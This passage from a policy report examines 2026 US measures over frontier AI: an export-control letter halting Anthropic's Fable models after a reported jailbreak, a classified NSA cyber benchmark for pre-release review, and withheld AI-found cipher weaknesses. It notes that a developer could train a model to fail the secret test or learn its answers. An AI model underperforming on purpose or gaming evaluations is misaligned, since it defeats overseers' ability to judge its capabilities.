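The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately inform one company by letter that certain transactions now need a licence. These letters, which lawyers call "is informed" letters, take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

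Lutnick cited two sources of authority:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows such a letter if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

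Neither fits the order very well. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer, and the firm knows of no precedent for using this provision to cover every foreign person in the world. The four House members pointed to the 2018 Act's requirement for public notice and review by other agencies before the department identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. His explanation covers such letters in general and does not clearly settle whether the 2018 Act's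 requirement applied to this order.

A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. A Fable user sends a prompt over the internet and gets a reply, but the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

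The government's best reply is probably that a model's answers can be technology, which the EAR define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that this could cover an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack, and a working exploit for an unknown flaw seems a plausible example. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help develop. Almost no requests to a general model involve hacking. Rozenshtein accepts that the department would have to justify a total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, but the reliability of those filters was the point in dispute.

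The department might also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. On that view, giving access to a model amounts to slowly giving the model away. But the deemed-export rule does not cover machine-readable object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review asks why distillation, which is also laborious and imperfect, should count as a release if handing over object code does not.

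Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exemption for published software. This seems optimistic, because the company had sold only access to Fable. It would have struggled to argue both that users receive no software and that it had already published the software.

The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's own employees. An engineer who handles model weights has direct access to the technology, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review treat access to weights as the clearest case for export control. Enforcing only that part of the order would not have affected customers, but it would have barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from a model whose safeguards the government wanted the company to repair.

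The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act. In case the government relied instead on its economic sanctions powers, the company also argued that those powers do not cover "informational materials". Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop. Daniel Bernstein's case had similarly ended without a final ruling because the government relaxed its encryption rules.

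The power remains useful to officials even without a ruling. In his last letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if another laboratory did not come forward voluntarily under President Trump's 2 June executive order on frontier models. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In 1980 an Energy Department lawyer had conceded that the born-secret law might work mainly as a threat, and Kessler described the letter in much the same way.

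### Comparison with a secrecy order

Unlike a patent secrecy order, Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to speak publicly, and the company criticized the order within hours of receiving it. James Constant, the radar inventor, had needed a permit even to discuss his patent application with his lawyer. The existence of Fable 5, its general abilities and Anthropic's account of the jailbreak all stayed public. Anthropic had never released the weights or the training methods, so the government had no need to make them secret.

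The order ended use of the models three days after their release. But anyone who had used Fable 5 in those three days kept whatever they had learned or built with it, including knowledge of any flaws they had found.

Most of the secrecy came from the government. Lutnick sent his letter confidentially, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments are still undisclosed. Anthropic's customers had no notice of the order and no say in how it ended. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the department was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

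Agencies keep thousands of secrecy orders in force with little public attention, but the export order lasted less than three weeks, probably mainly because Fable 5 already had customers. By Anthropic's count, the government had recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom could see that it was gone. An inventor under a secrecy order usually has no customers yet and cannot tell potential ones about the invention. If Lutnick had sent the same letter before 9 June, Anthropic could still have objected, but no customers would have lost a product they were already using.

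## The classified test for frontier models in the United States

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler process for models of that kind. Under the order, the government invites developers to let it examine their most capable models before release, and taking part is voluntary. The test that determines which models qualify is classified, and the White House has also withheld the rules for taking part.

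### What the order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to produce a test and a "voluntary framework" for using it. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency).

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks that evaluators use to compare models. The tasks presumably include finding and exploiting flaws in software, though the order does not list any. Officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

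The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold. In the interpretation given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it also covers deciding whether a particular model has reached the threshold, so the same official would both set the threshold and apply it.

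The framework is supposed to let a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

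The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners may have it to themselves, so officials could see a model well over a month before ordinary customers. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days before public release, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives objected that this would slow their products. Because the 90 days ran until public release, the cut to 30 is somewhat smaller than it looks.

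Officials can hardly judge a model without using it, so a developer presumably has to provide some access before the 30 days begin. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria. A company near the frontier would therefore have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

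The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't base a licensing system on the order, but they keep their powers under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department's use of export rules on 12 June was thus consistent with the wording, although the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a "stark contradiction". A company that had taken the clause as a promise would have good reason to feel misled.

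Under a final clause, no one has a right to enforce the order against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer would need another legal ground, such as a signed agreement, to sue them.

### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

Before the framework existed, OpenAI went through an informal version of this process with its restricted release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned open access. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The restricted stage lasted about two weeks.

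It is unclear how far officials chose the first users. They may have picked or vetoed some of these partners, or only received OpenAI's list. Under the executive order, officials are expected to help select partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts roughly 100 organizations with approved access to restricted models and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

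Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, described GPT-5.6 on 29 June as "waiting for government approval". Legally, OpenAI could have launched the model to everyone on the first day without approval. But Anthropic's shutdown had shown what could happen to a company that refused a request. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the summer's launches worked, though not of the order itself.

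### The framework stays private

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told reporters it was complete but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

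Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August. Reports differ on what the companies knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed much from the draft. On the day of the briefing, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said only participating companies would get the details.

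Some of the framework's contents leaked within hours. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to finished as possible.

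This definition doesn't quite match the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish closed models from open ones. "National security risks" could cover much more than hacking. The framework also leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a lobbyist told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models, whose makers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open models. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a review before release would arguably matter more for open models than for closed ones.

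AI companies were still confused after the briefing about which types of models the government would review, according to a report carried later in August by KEYT, a California television station. A White House official said the administration was still working with industry on implementation.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed the next day that the White House had not released it. The framework was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers and who has access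 to it among the unanswered questions. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so the two are not independent assessments, but it is easy to verify that the framework had not been published.

### What a developer may have to keep quiet

The order makes the government's test secret but does not restrict the company's technology. This is ordinary classification of the government's own work, and a developer can still publish the results of its own tests.

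Whether a developer may publish the government's result is much less certain. The order lists "nondisclosure requirements" among the conditions on the government's access to the model, alongside protections for intellectual property and against insider risk. They therefore seem intended mainly to stop officials from leaking the company's secrets. The framework is supposed to fill in the details, and no public document states what a developer may say about its own result.

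The government could bind a developer to secrecy in two ways. If officials classify the assessment, they can share it only with employees who hold clearances, and those employees would break the law by repeating it to uncleared people, perhaps including the engineers who would have to fix the problem. Alternatively, the company could sign a confidentiality clause in return for the review, much like KMS Industries' no-fund contract. Both ways require the company's agreement, so a developer that stayed out of the process would have no government result to keep secret.

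If a company agreed and then learned that its model was over the threshold, it could keep the score secret but would struggle to hide the designation. A delayed launch with a short list of approved users would make the reason fairly obvious. In June OpenAI publicly attributed its limited launch to a government request, and Anthropic published what it said was a government center's opinion of its safeguards. Both events came before the framework was finished, and the final terms may be stricter. Realistically, the company could keep secret only how far the model exceeded the threshold and which tasks it completed. Attackers would want those details, but so would a hospital or bank deciding whether to trust the model with its network.

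### The argument over secrecy

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*), so others have had to make the case for secrecy.

The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. A developer that had the tasks could train its model on the answers, and the score would no longer measure the model's ability. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail. If the tasks use unrepaired flaws in real software, publishing them would reveal those flaws to criminals. Publishing a detailed test would also show foreign governments which kinds of attack American officials can recognize and which they might miss. A columnist for Semafor argues that the real purpose of the process is to give the government a head start on what is coming, and that knowledge of cyberattack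 and defense is worth keeping private anyway.

These reasons barely apply to the framework. A foreign hacker learns nothing useful from how long a review lasts, who signs the decision or how a company can appeal. ARI and the other signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions, but they ask it to release the standards, structure and operating details. KEYT reports that some people in Washington defend the administration's approach for its flexibility, since fixed rules could soon be out of date. That is a good argument for rules that are easy to change, but officials can revise a published document too.

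Critics object most to the lack of any outside check. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

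The NSA both attacks and defends networks, which makes this worse. It might want a dangerous model off the market, or might want to use it first, and outsiders cannot tell which motive shaped a decision. Critics distrusted the DES tables for well over a decade for the same reason, although the tables turned out to be sound. Secrecy may likewise prevent anyone from trusting the NSA's test of AI models, even if the test is excellent.

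Secrecy also leaves room for favoritism. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. In the other, it holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria, a rejected applicant would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

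Smaller companies' more immediate complaint is about competition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Most small developers probably don't have models powerful enough to be covered, so the review itself would have little effect on them. But they could lose business if larger rivals advertised that their models had passed a government security review that smaller companies knew too little about to join.

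### Publishing the threshold but not the test

De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models before release. Under De Mooy's proposal, the test items and specific technical findings would stay secret, but the government would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director reaches a decision. Each review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Developers could appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were.

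She cites export control as her precedent. The rules for encryption and computing hardware set public limits, such as one on key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A company could therefore work out its obligations without seeing anything secret.

The comparison is useful, but it makes the proposal look slightly better than it is. Skill at hacking has no unit of measurement comparable to the number of bits in an encryption key. The nearest substitute is the amount of computing used in training, and some laws and bills set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. De Mooy herself thinks this number can only screen models for closer examination, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, and cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without crossing the threshold. A public limit can also reveal a government's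 capabilities. When the United States allowed 40-bit encryption to be exported freely but restricted anything much stronger, foreign buyers could guess which products the NSA was able to read.

A rough public screen would solve the problem developers complain about most, because a company would know to expect a review before it finished training a model. Officials could still use the classified test to decide whether the model was dangerous.

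The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's security center, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the NSA.

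A separate accord between the administration and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, does provide for outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire them by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. Nothing announced so far has these auditors examine the NSA's test.

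## The undisclosed cryptographic findings of 2026

The NSA's classified test measures what a model can do, but by late 2026 officials also had to deal with discoveries that models had already made. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately used models to find weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the government but have not published which ciphers are affected or how an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

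Anthropic also published four cryptography papers that same week, and many people confused them with the unpublished weaknesses. The papers mainly concern post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. The unpublished weaknesses are in encryption already in use that the newer methods are meant to replace.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

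On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. Speculation grew quickly, according to a timeline on the blog thezvi. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew about an Anthropic paper from a briefing, posted its title scrambled by a one-way hash function. He had not added random text to the title before scrambling it, so anyone could test guesses, and someone had found the right one by the next morning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes another rumor, that models were close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption.

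Anthropic released the papers that evening, 30 November. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. Two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices. Their extra symmetry keeps keys small but might give an attacker something to exploit.

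Using unreleased Claude models, Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than any earlier method, but only when the keys are very large. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³) steps:

| Key size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
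| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^512 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 steps | 2^1728 steps |

The new attack far outperforms older ones at the larger size but is much worse at the smaller one. Anthropic's algorithm likewise beats older attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and it also needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

Anthropic had shown drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers. More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend and agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. One member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell, said the attack would need unrealistic computing resources, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. The other three papers slightly strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic still said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured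 lattices.

### The statements of 2 December

Two days later the NSA issued two statements, one of them with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Both disclosed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from those in the lattice papers, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

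The two statements had very different tones. In its own statement, the NSA described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In the joint statement, the three agencies wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters wrote in *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*, published by iTnews, that it could not reconcile the two.

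Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the agencies were answering different questions. A spy service can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once it has a way to break the cipher. An organization whose files must stay secret for decades therefore has a problem today. His reading of the wording seems right, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. But the NSA had put its name to both statements on the same day, and neither statement explained the difference.

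The agencies did not name the affected ciphers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in accompanying guidance, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for national security systems. Some are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The guidance did not describe any of them as broken, and it suggested larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

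The outside cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that the findings concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods with much shorter keys than RSA. The Financial Times then reported, citing two people familiar with the disclosures, that the findings did not compromise the common 2,048-bit version of RSA. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, notes that this fits Valsorda's guess without confirming it. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one such curve, P-256. This may also point to elliptic curves, although the NSA's guidance would have been reason enough for the move.

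### The companies and the British

Late on 2 December, eight technology companies urged organizations to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The Associated Press's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They seem to have prepared the statement in a hurry. Some versions included SpaceX, and Elon Musk later said he had missed the request to sign.

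Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was the most direct, writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something." He added that it was a big deal and that he could not give all the details yet. So at least one company outside the two laboratories knew more than the public did.

Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the first confirmation from another government. "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," he told the Financial Times, though he saw no immediate danger. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* calls this independent confirmation. His statement is good evidence that the finding is real, but his center is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner, and the published remarks do not show whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves.

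On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that they were the source of the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common ciphers.

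They left open whether both laboratories had found the same weakness. If so, an outsider with a good enough model could probably find it too. Two unrelated flaws would be more worrying in another way, because there might be many more.

The White House circulated the statement with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House accord on AI. An unnamed official told Caputo and his colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

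### The reported request to stop research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the request to some weeks earlier, before the rumors began.

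The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. By 4 December neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied it, and the companies' joint statement the next day did not mention a pause. Faisal describes the Times as the only source for the request, while Cornelißen writes that the Financial Times also reported it. Even if both papers did, they may have spoken to the same people. Both accounts describe a request and mention no secrecy order, export letter or other legal order.

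OpenAI had apparently restricted the work on its own before that. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff in mid-November not to use its models on mathematics that might undermine encryption. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". An NSA request to OpenAI may therefore have changed little in practice. The Times also reported that the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and was closely guarding the results.

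The joint statement makes the report somewhat more plausible, since it confirms that the companies were in close contact with the government over these findings. But agreeing on when to publish a result is different from agreeing to stop looking for more, and the companies seemed to argue against stopping. They said testing their models' cryptographic abilities gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

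The best reason for a pause is that every new finding is another secret that could leak. A laboratory that sets many researchers and models to work on ciphers may produce attacks faster than anyone can repair the affected systems. A small team reduces that risk, but it also means fewer people look for flaws in the replacement ciphers, and users most need to know about those flaws before they finish migrating. The NSA, which has its own interest in breaking codes, would presumably see everything the team found.

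Refusing might also have been awkward for the two companies, because the NSA director sets the threshold for covered frontier models and Anthropic's shutdown in June had followed its refusal of an informal request. None of the reports describes a threat this time, and both companies had their own reasons to be careful.

### Withholding as coordinated disclosure

Security researchers often delay publishing a flaw so that criminals don't learn a method before users have a defense. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the people who can repair the flaw, waits while they do so, and then publishes. The finder usually sets a deadline, because never publishing would leave other users exposed and let the maker put off the repair indefinitely.

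This practice differs from indefinite secrecy because a repair is under way, competent outsiders can check the finding, and the secrecy has an end date. The 2026 findings meet the first condition well, the second partly, and the third poorly.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to the end of 2027. It had planned to replace encryption first and digital signatures later, because a spy can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it later, but usually has to forge a signature before someone checks it. Cloudflare now plans to replace both at the same time, which may mean it takes the risk of forgery in the next few years more seriously.

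The federal timetable is slower. Matishak and Martin report that a June executive order requires agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, and to finish the rest by 2035. A software company can often send all its users a corrected program in a day, but no single maker controls a cipher. Thousands of organizations must first find where their systems use it, and some of the equipment cannot be updated.

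There is little evidence of outside review. The British center has vouched for the discovery, and Cloudflare knows something about it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its opinion of the lattice papers, but no comparable group is known to have examined the unpublished weaknesses. Independent cryptographers could examine them under a confidentiality agreement, much as they saw the lattice papers in draft, and confirm how serious the weaknesses are without revealing the method.

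Neither company has announced an end date. Prince's "yet" suggests that he expected to say more. The laboratories' own migration deadlines would be natural times to publish, but the laboratories have not tied publication to them. The choice is harder than with an ordinary software flaw, because migration protects only future messages. Anyone who has recorded old traffic could still decrypt it if the method came out in 2028, so there will always be some argument for waiting longer. Another reason to wait, though a less public-spirited one, is that the NSA might want to use the method on foreign traffic it has recorded.

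One compromise would be to name the affected ciphers well before explaining the attack. An organization with limited staff could then replace the vulnerable systems first. Naming the ciphers would help attackers decide where to look, but half the field is already guessing elliptic curves, so the government may not be protecting much by refusing to confirm or deny that guess.

### Objections to how it was handled

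The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought Anthropic should simply have published the lattice papers. He called the delay a failed attempt at responsible disclosure and wrote that everyone who "kept this secret for weeks caused unnecessary panic". He has a good case on the papers alone, because the attack threatened nobody in the near term, so there was nothing to repair before publication, and the delay gave rumors time to spread.

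Thezvi replied that critics were blaming Anthropic for the way other people had covered the papers. Many had also wrongly assumed that because this result was harmless, the laboratories had nothing worse. Anthropic could hardly have corrected them without revealing that it had other findings. Its caution also looks more reasonable given that it could not be sure how serious the lattice attack was until it had tested whether the method extended to real key sizes and experts had looked at it.

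The announcements of 2 December are harder to defend. Caputo and his colleagues describe a chaotic week in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell below $52,000, while shares in some cybersecurity companies rose more than 13 percent. On 4 December the former hedge fund manager Martin Shkreli joked that someone had proved ordinary computers could efficiently do anything a quantum computer can. Chen had to deny it publicly, since outsiders could not easily rule it out while the real discovery was secret.

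A single statement on 2 December could have covered most of what the companies disclosed three days later, including that the new findings did not affect the post-quantum standards. None of that would have helped an attacker much. Officials may have needed the time to agree on the wording, or they may have wanted to scare organizations that had ignored years of milder warnings. ITPro cites a survey in which only 27 percent of companies were on course to take the necessary precautions in time.

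The Cryptography Incident Review Group had already urged AI laboratories to adopt a more lasting measure, which was to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful to cryptographers because people come to trust a cipher only after many attempts to break it have failed. Laboratories could publish much of this without revealing a working attack, but a pause on research would leave them with less to share.

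### Comparison with the DES agreement

IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis is the closest precedent, because in both cases a private company found an attack on ciphers and kept the method secret after talking to the NSA.

| | DES | 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the discovery | An IBM team, by 1974; the NSA may have known already | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately, testing unreleased models |
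| Who asked for silence | The NSA | Both companies consulted the government on disclosure; the NSA reportedly asked for a research pause |
| Who was warned | No one outside IBM and the NSA, as far as the record shows | The US government, Cloudflare and apparently British officials; then everyone, in general terms |
| What the public was told | That some design rules were sensitive, with no mention of an attack | That some current encryption has weaknesses and that users should replace it |
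| When the method came out | 1990, when outsiders published it | Still unpublished on 5 December 2026 |

The public learned far more in 2026 than it had with DES, but this does not necessarily mean that the NSA had become more open. IBM found its attack while designing DES, so it could build in the defense before anyone used the cipher. In 2026 the vulnerable ciphers were already in browsers, banks and phones around the world, and the government could not get them replaced without telling the owners of those systems that something was wrong.

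IBM's silence left the users of other ciphers exposed without warning. In 2026, however, anyone who followed the news received the same advice, including foreign governments whose messages the NSA would like to read. The victims will therefore be people who cannot migrate quickly or who did not take such a vague warning seriously.

The laboratories also went to the government before they published. The NSA had not asked academic authors to do this under its voluntary review scheme of the 1980s.

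Secrecy has created a problem of trust, as it did with the unexplained tables in DES. The public has to take the word of the NSA and two companies that it should abandon one family of ciphers and move to another. Two days earlier, Anthropic had publicly described that second family as slightly less trustworthy than before. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA kept the lattice-based standards in its guidance, at their highest security settings.

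This time, however, users have a partial way around the problem. The same guidance points to hybrid methods, which combine a conventional algorithm with a post-quantum one to agree on a key, so an attacker has to break both to read the messages. A company that uses a hybrid therefore doesn't have to decide whether the undisclosed weaknesses or the lattice papers are the greater danger. Browsers and cloud providers were already introducing hybrids.

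## Which legal powers could impose secrecy on frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods for attacking ciphers, apparently without any legal order. If either had decided to publish, officials who wanted to stop it would have needed a legal power that covered what the company planned to release. The table compares the existing powers across the four things a government might want to keep secret.

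| Power | Weights | Training methods | Findings about capability | Discoveries made by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | No | Only if someone applies for a patent | No | Only if someone applies for a patent |
| Ordinary classification | Only if the government owns, paid for or controls them | Same condition | Yes for government tests, no for a company's own | Only from government work |
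| Atomic Energy Act | Perhaps, if users can extract nuclear secrets from them | No | Only if the finding reveals nuclear information | Yes, on nuclear subjects |
| Export licensing | Against foreigners, until published | Against foreigners, until published | Rarely | Some technologies, against foreigners, until published |
| Defense Production Act | Officials may get access, but the owner can still speak | Same | Same | Same |
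| Emergency economic powers | Foreign dealings only, and doubtful | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Request backed by leverage | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees |

Two of these powers can bar a company with no government ties from telling other Americans what it has found. A patent secrecy order can do this only after someone applies for a patent, and the Atomic Energy Act can do it only for nuclear subjects.

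### Patent orders and ordinary classification

A patent application might describe a training method or a new compound, but it would hardly ever consist of model weights or a test score. Patent secrecy is even harder to apply to discoveries that a model makes largely by itself, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human being can be an inventor. If a model designs a new explosive with little human help, the laboratory may be unable to patent it and so has less reason to file the application that would allow a secrecy order. Nobody can patent a weakness in a cipher, because it is a mathematical fact. Patent secrecy therefore could not have covered the 2026 findings, though it might cover a machine built to exploit them.

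Ordinary classification applies when the government does the work or pays for it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to let the Department of War use its models on classified military networks. Running a commercial model on such a network does not make its weights government information. A version trained on classified documents would be different, because a user might be able to extract those documents from it.

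Government testing of a developer's model before release raises a harder problem. If a government tester prompts the model and it produces a new attack on a cipher, the agency can classify that output as its own work. But if an engineer at the company who knows nothing of the test later gets the same output on the company's computers, the engineer's copy seems to be unclassified.

Officials might argue that they "control" what the model produces because they hold it during the review. That reading seems weak, since temporary access to someone's property does not usually give control over everything the owner later learns from it. It would also give developers a strong reason not to volunteer for review.

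### A model that produces weapon designs

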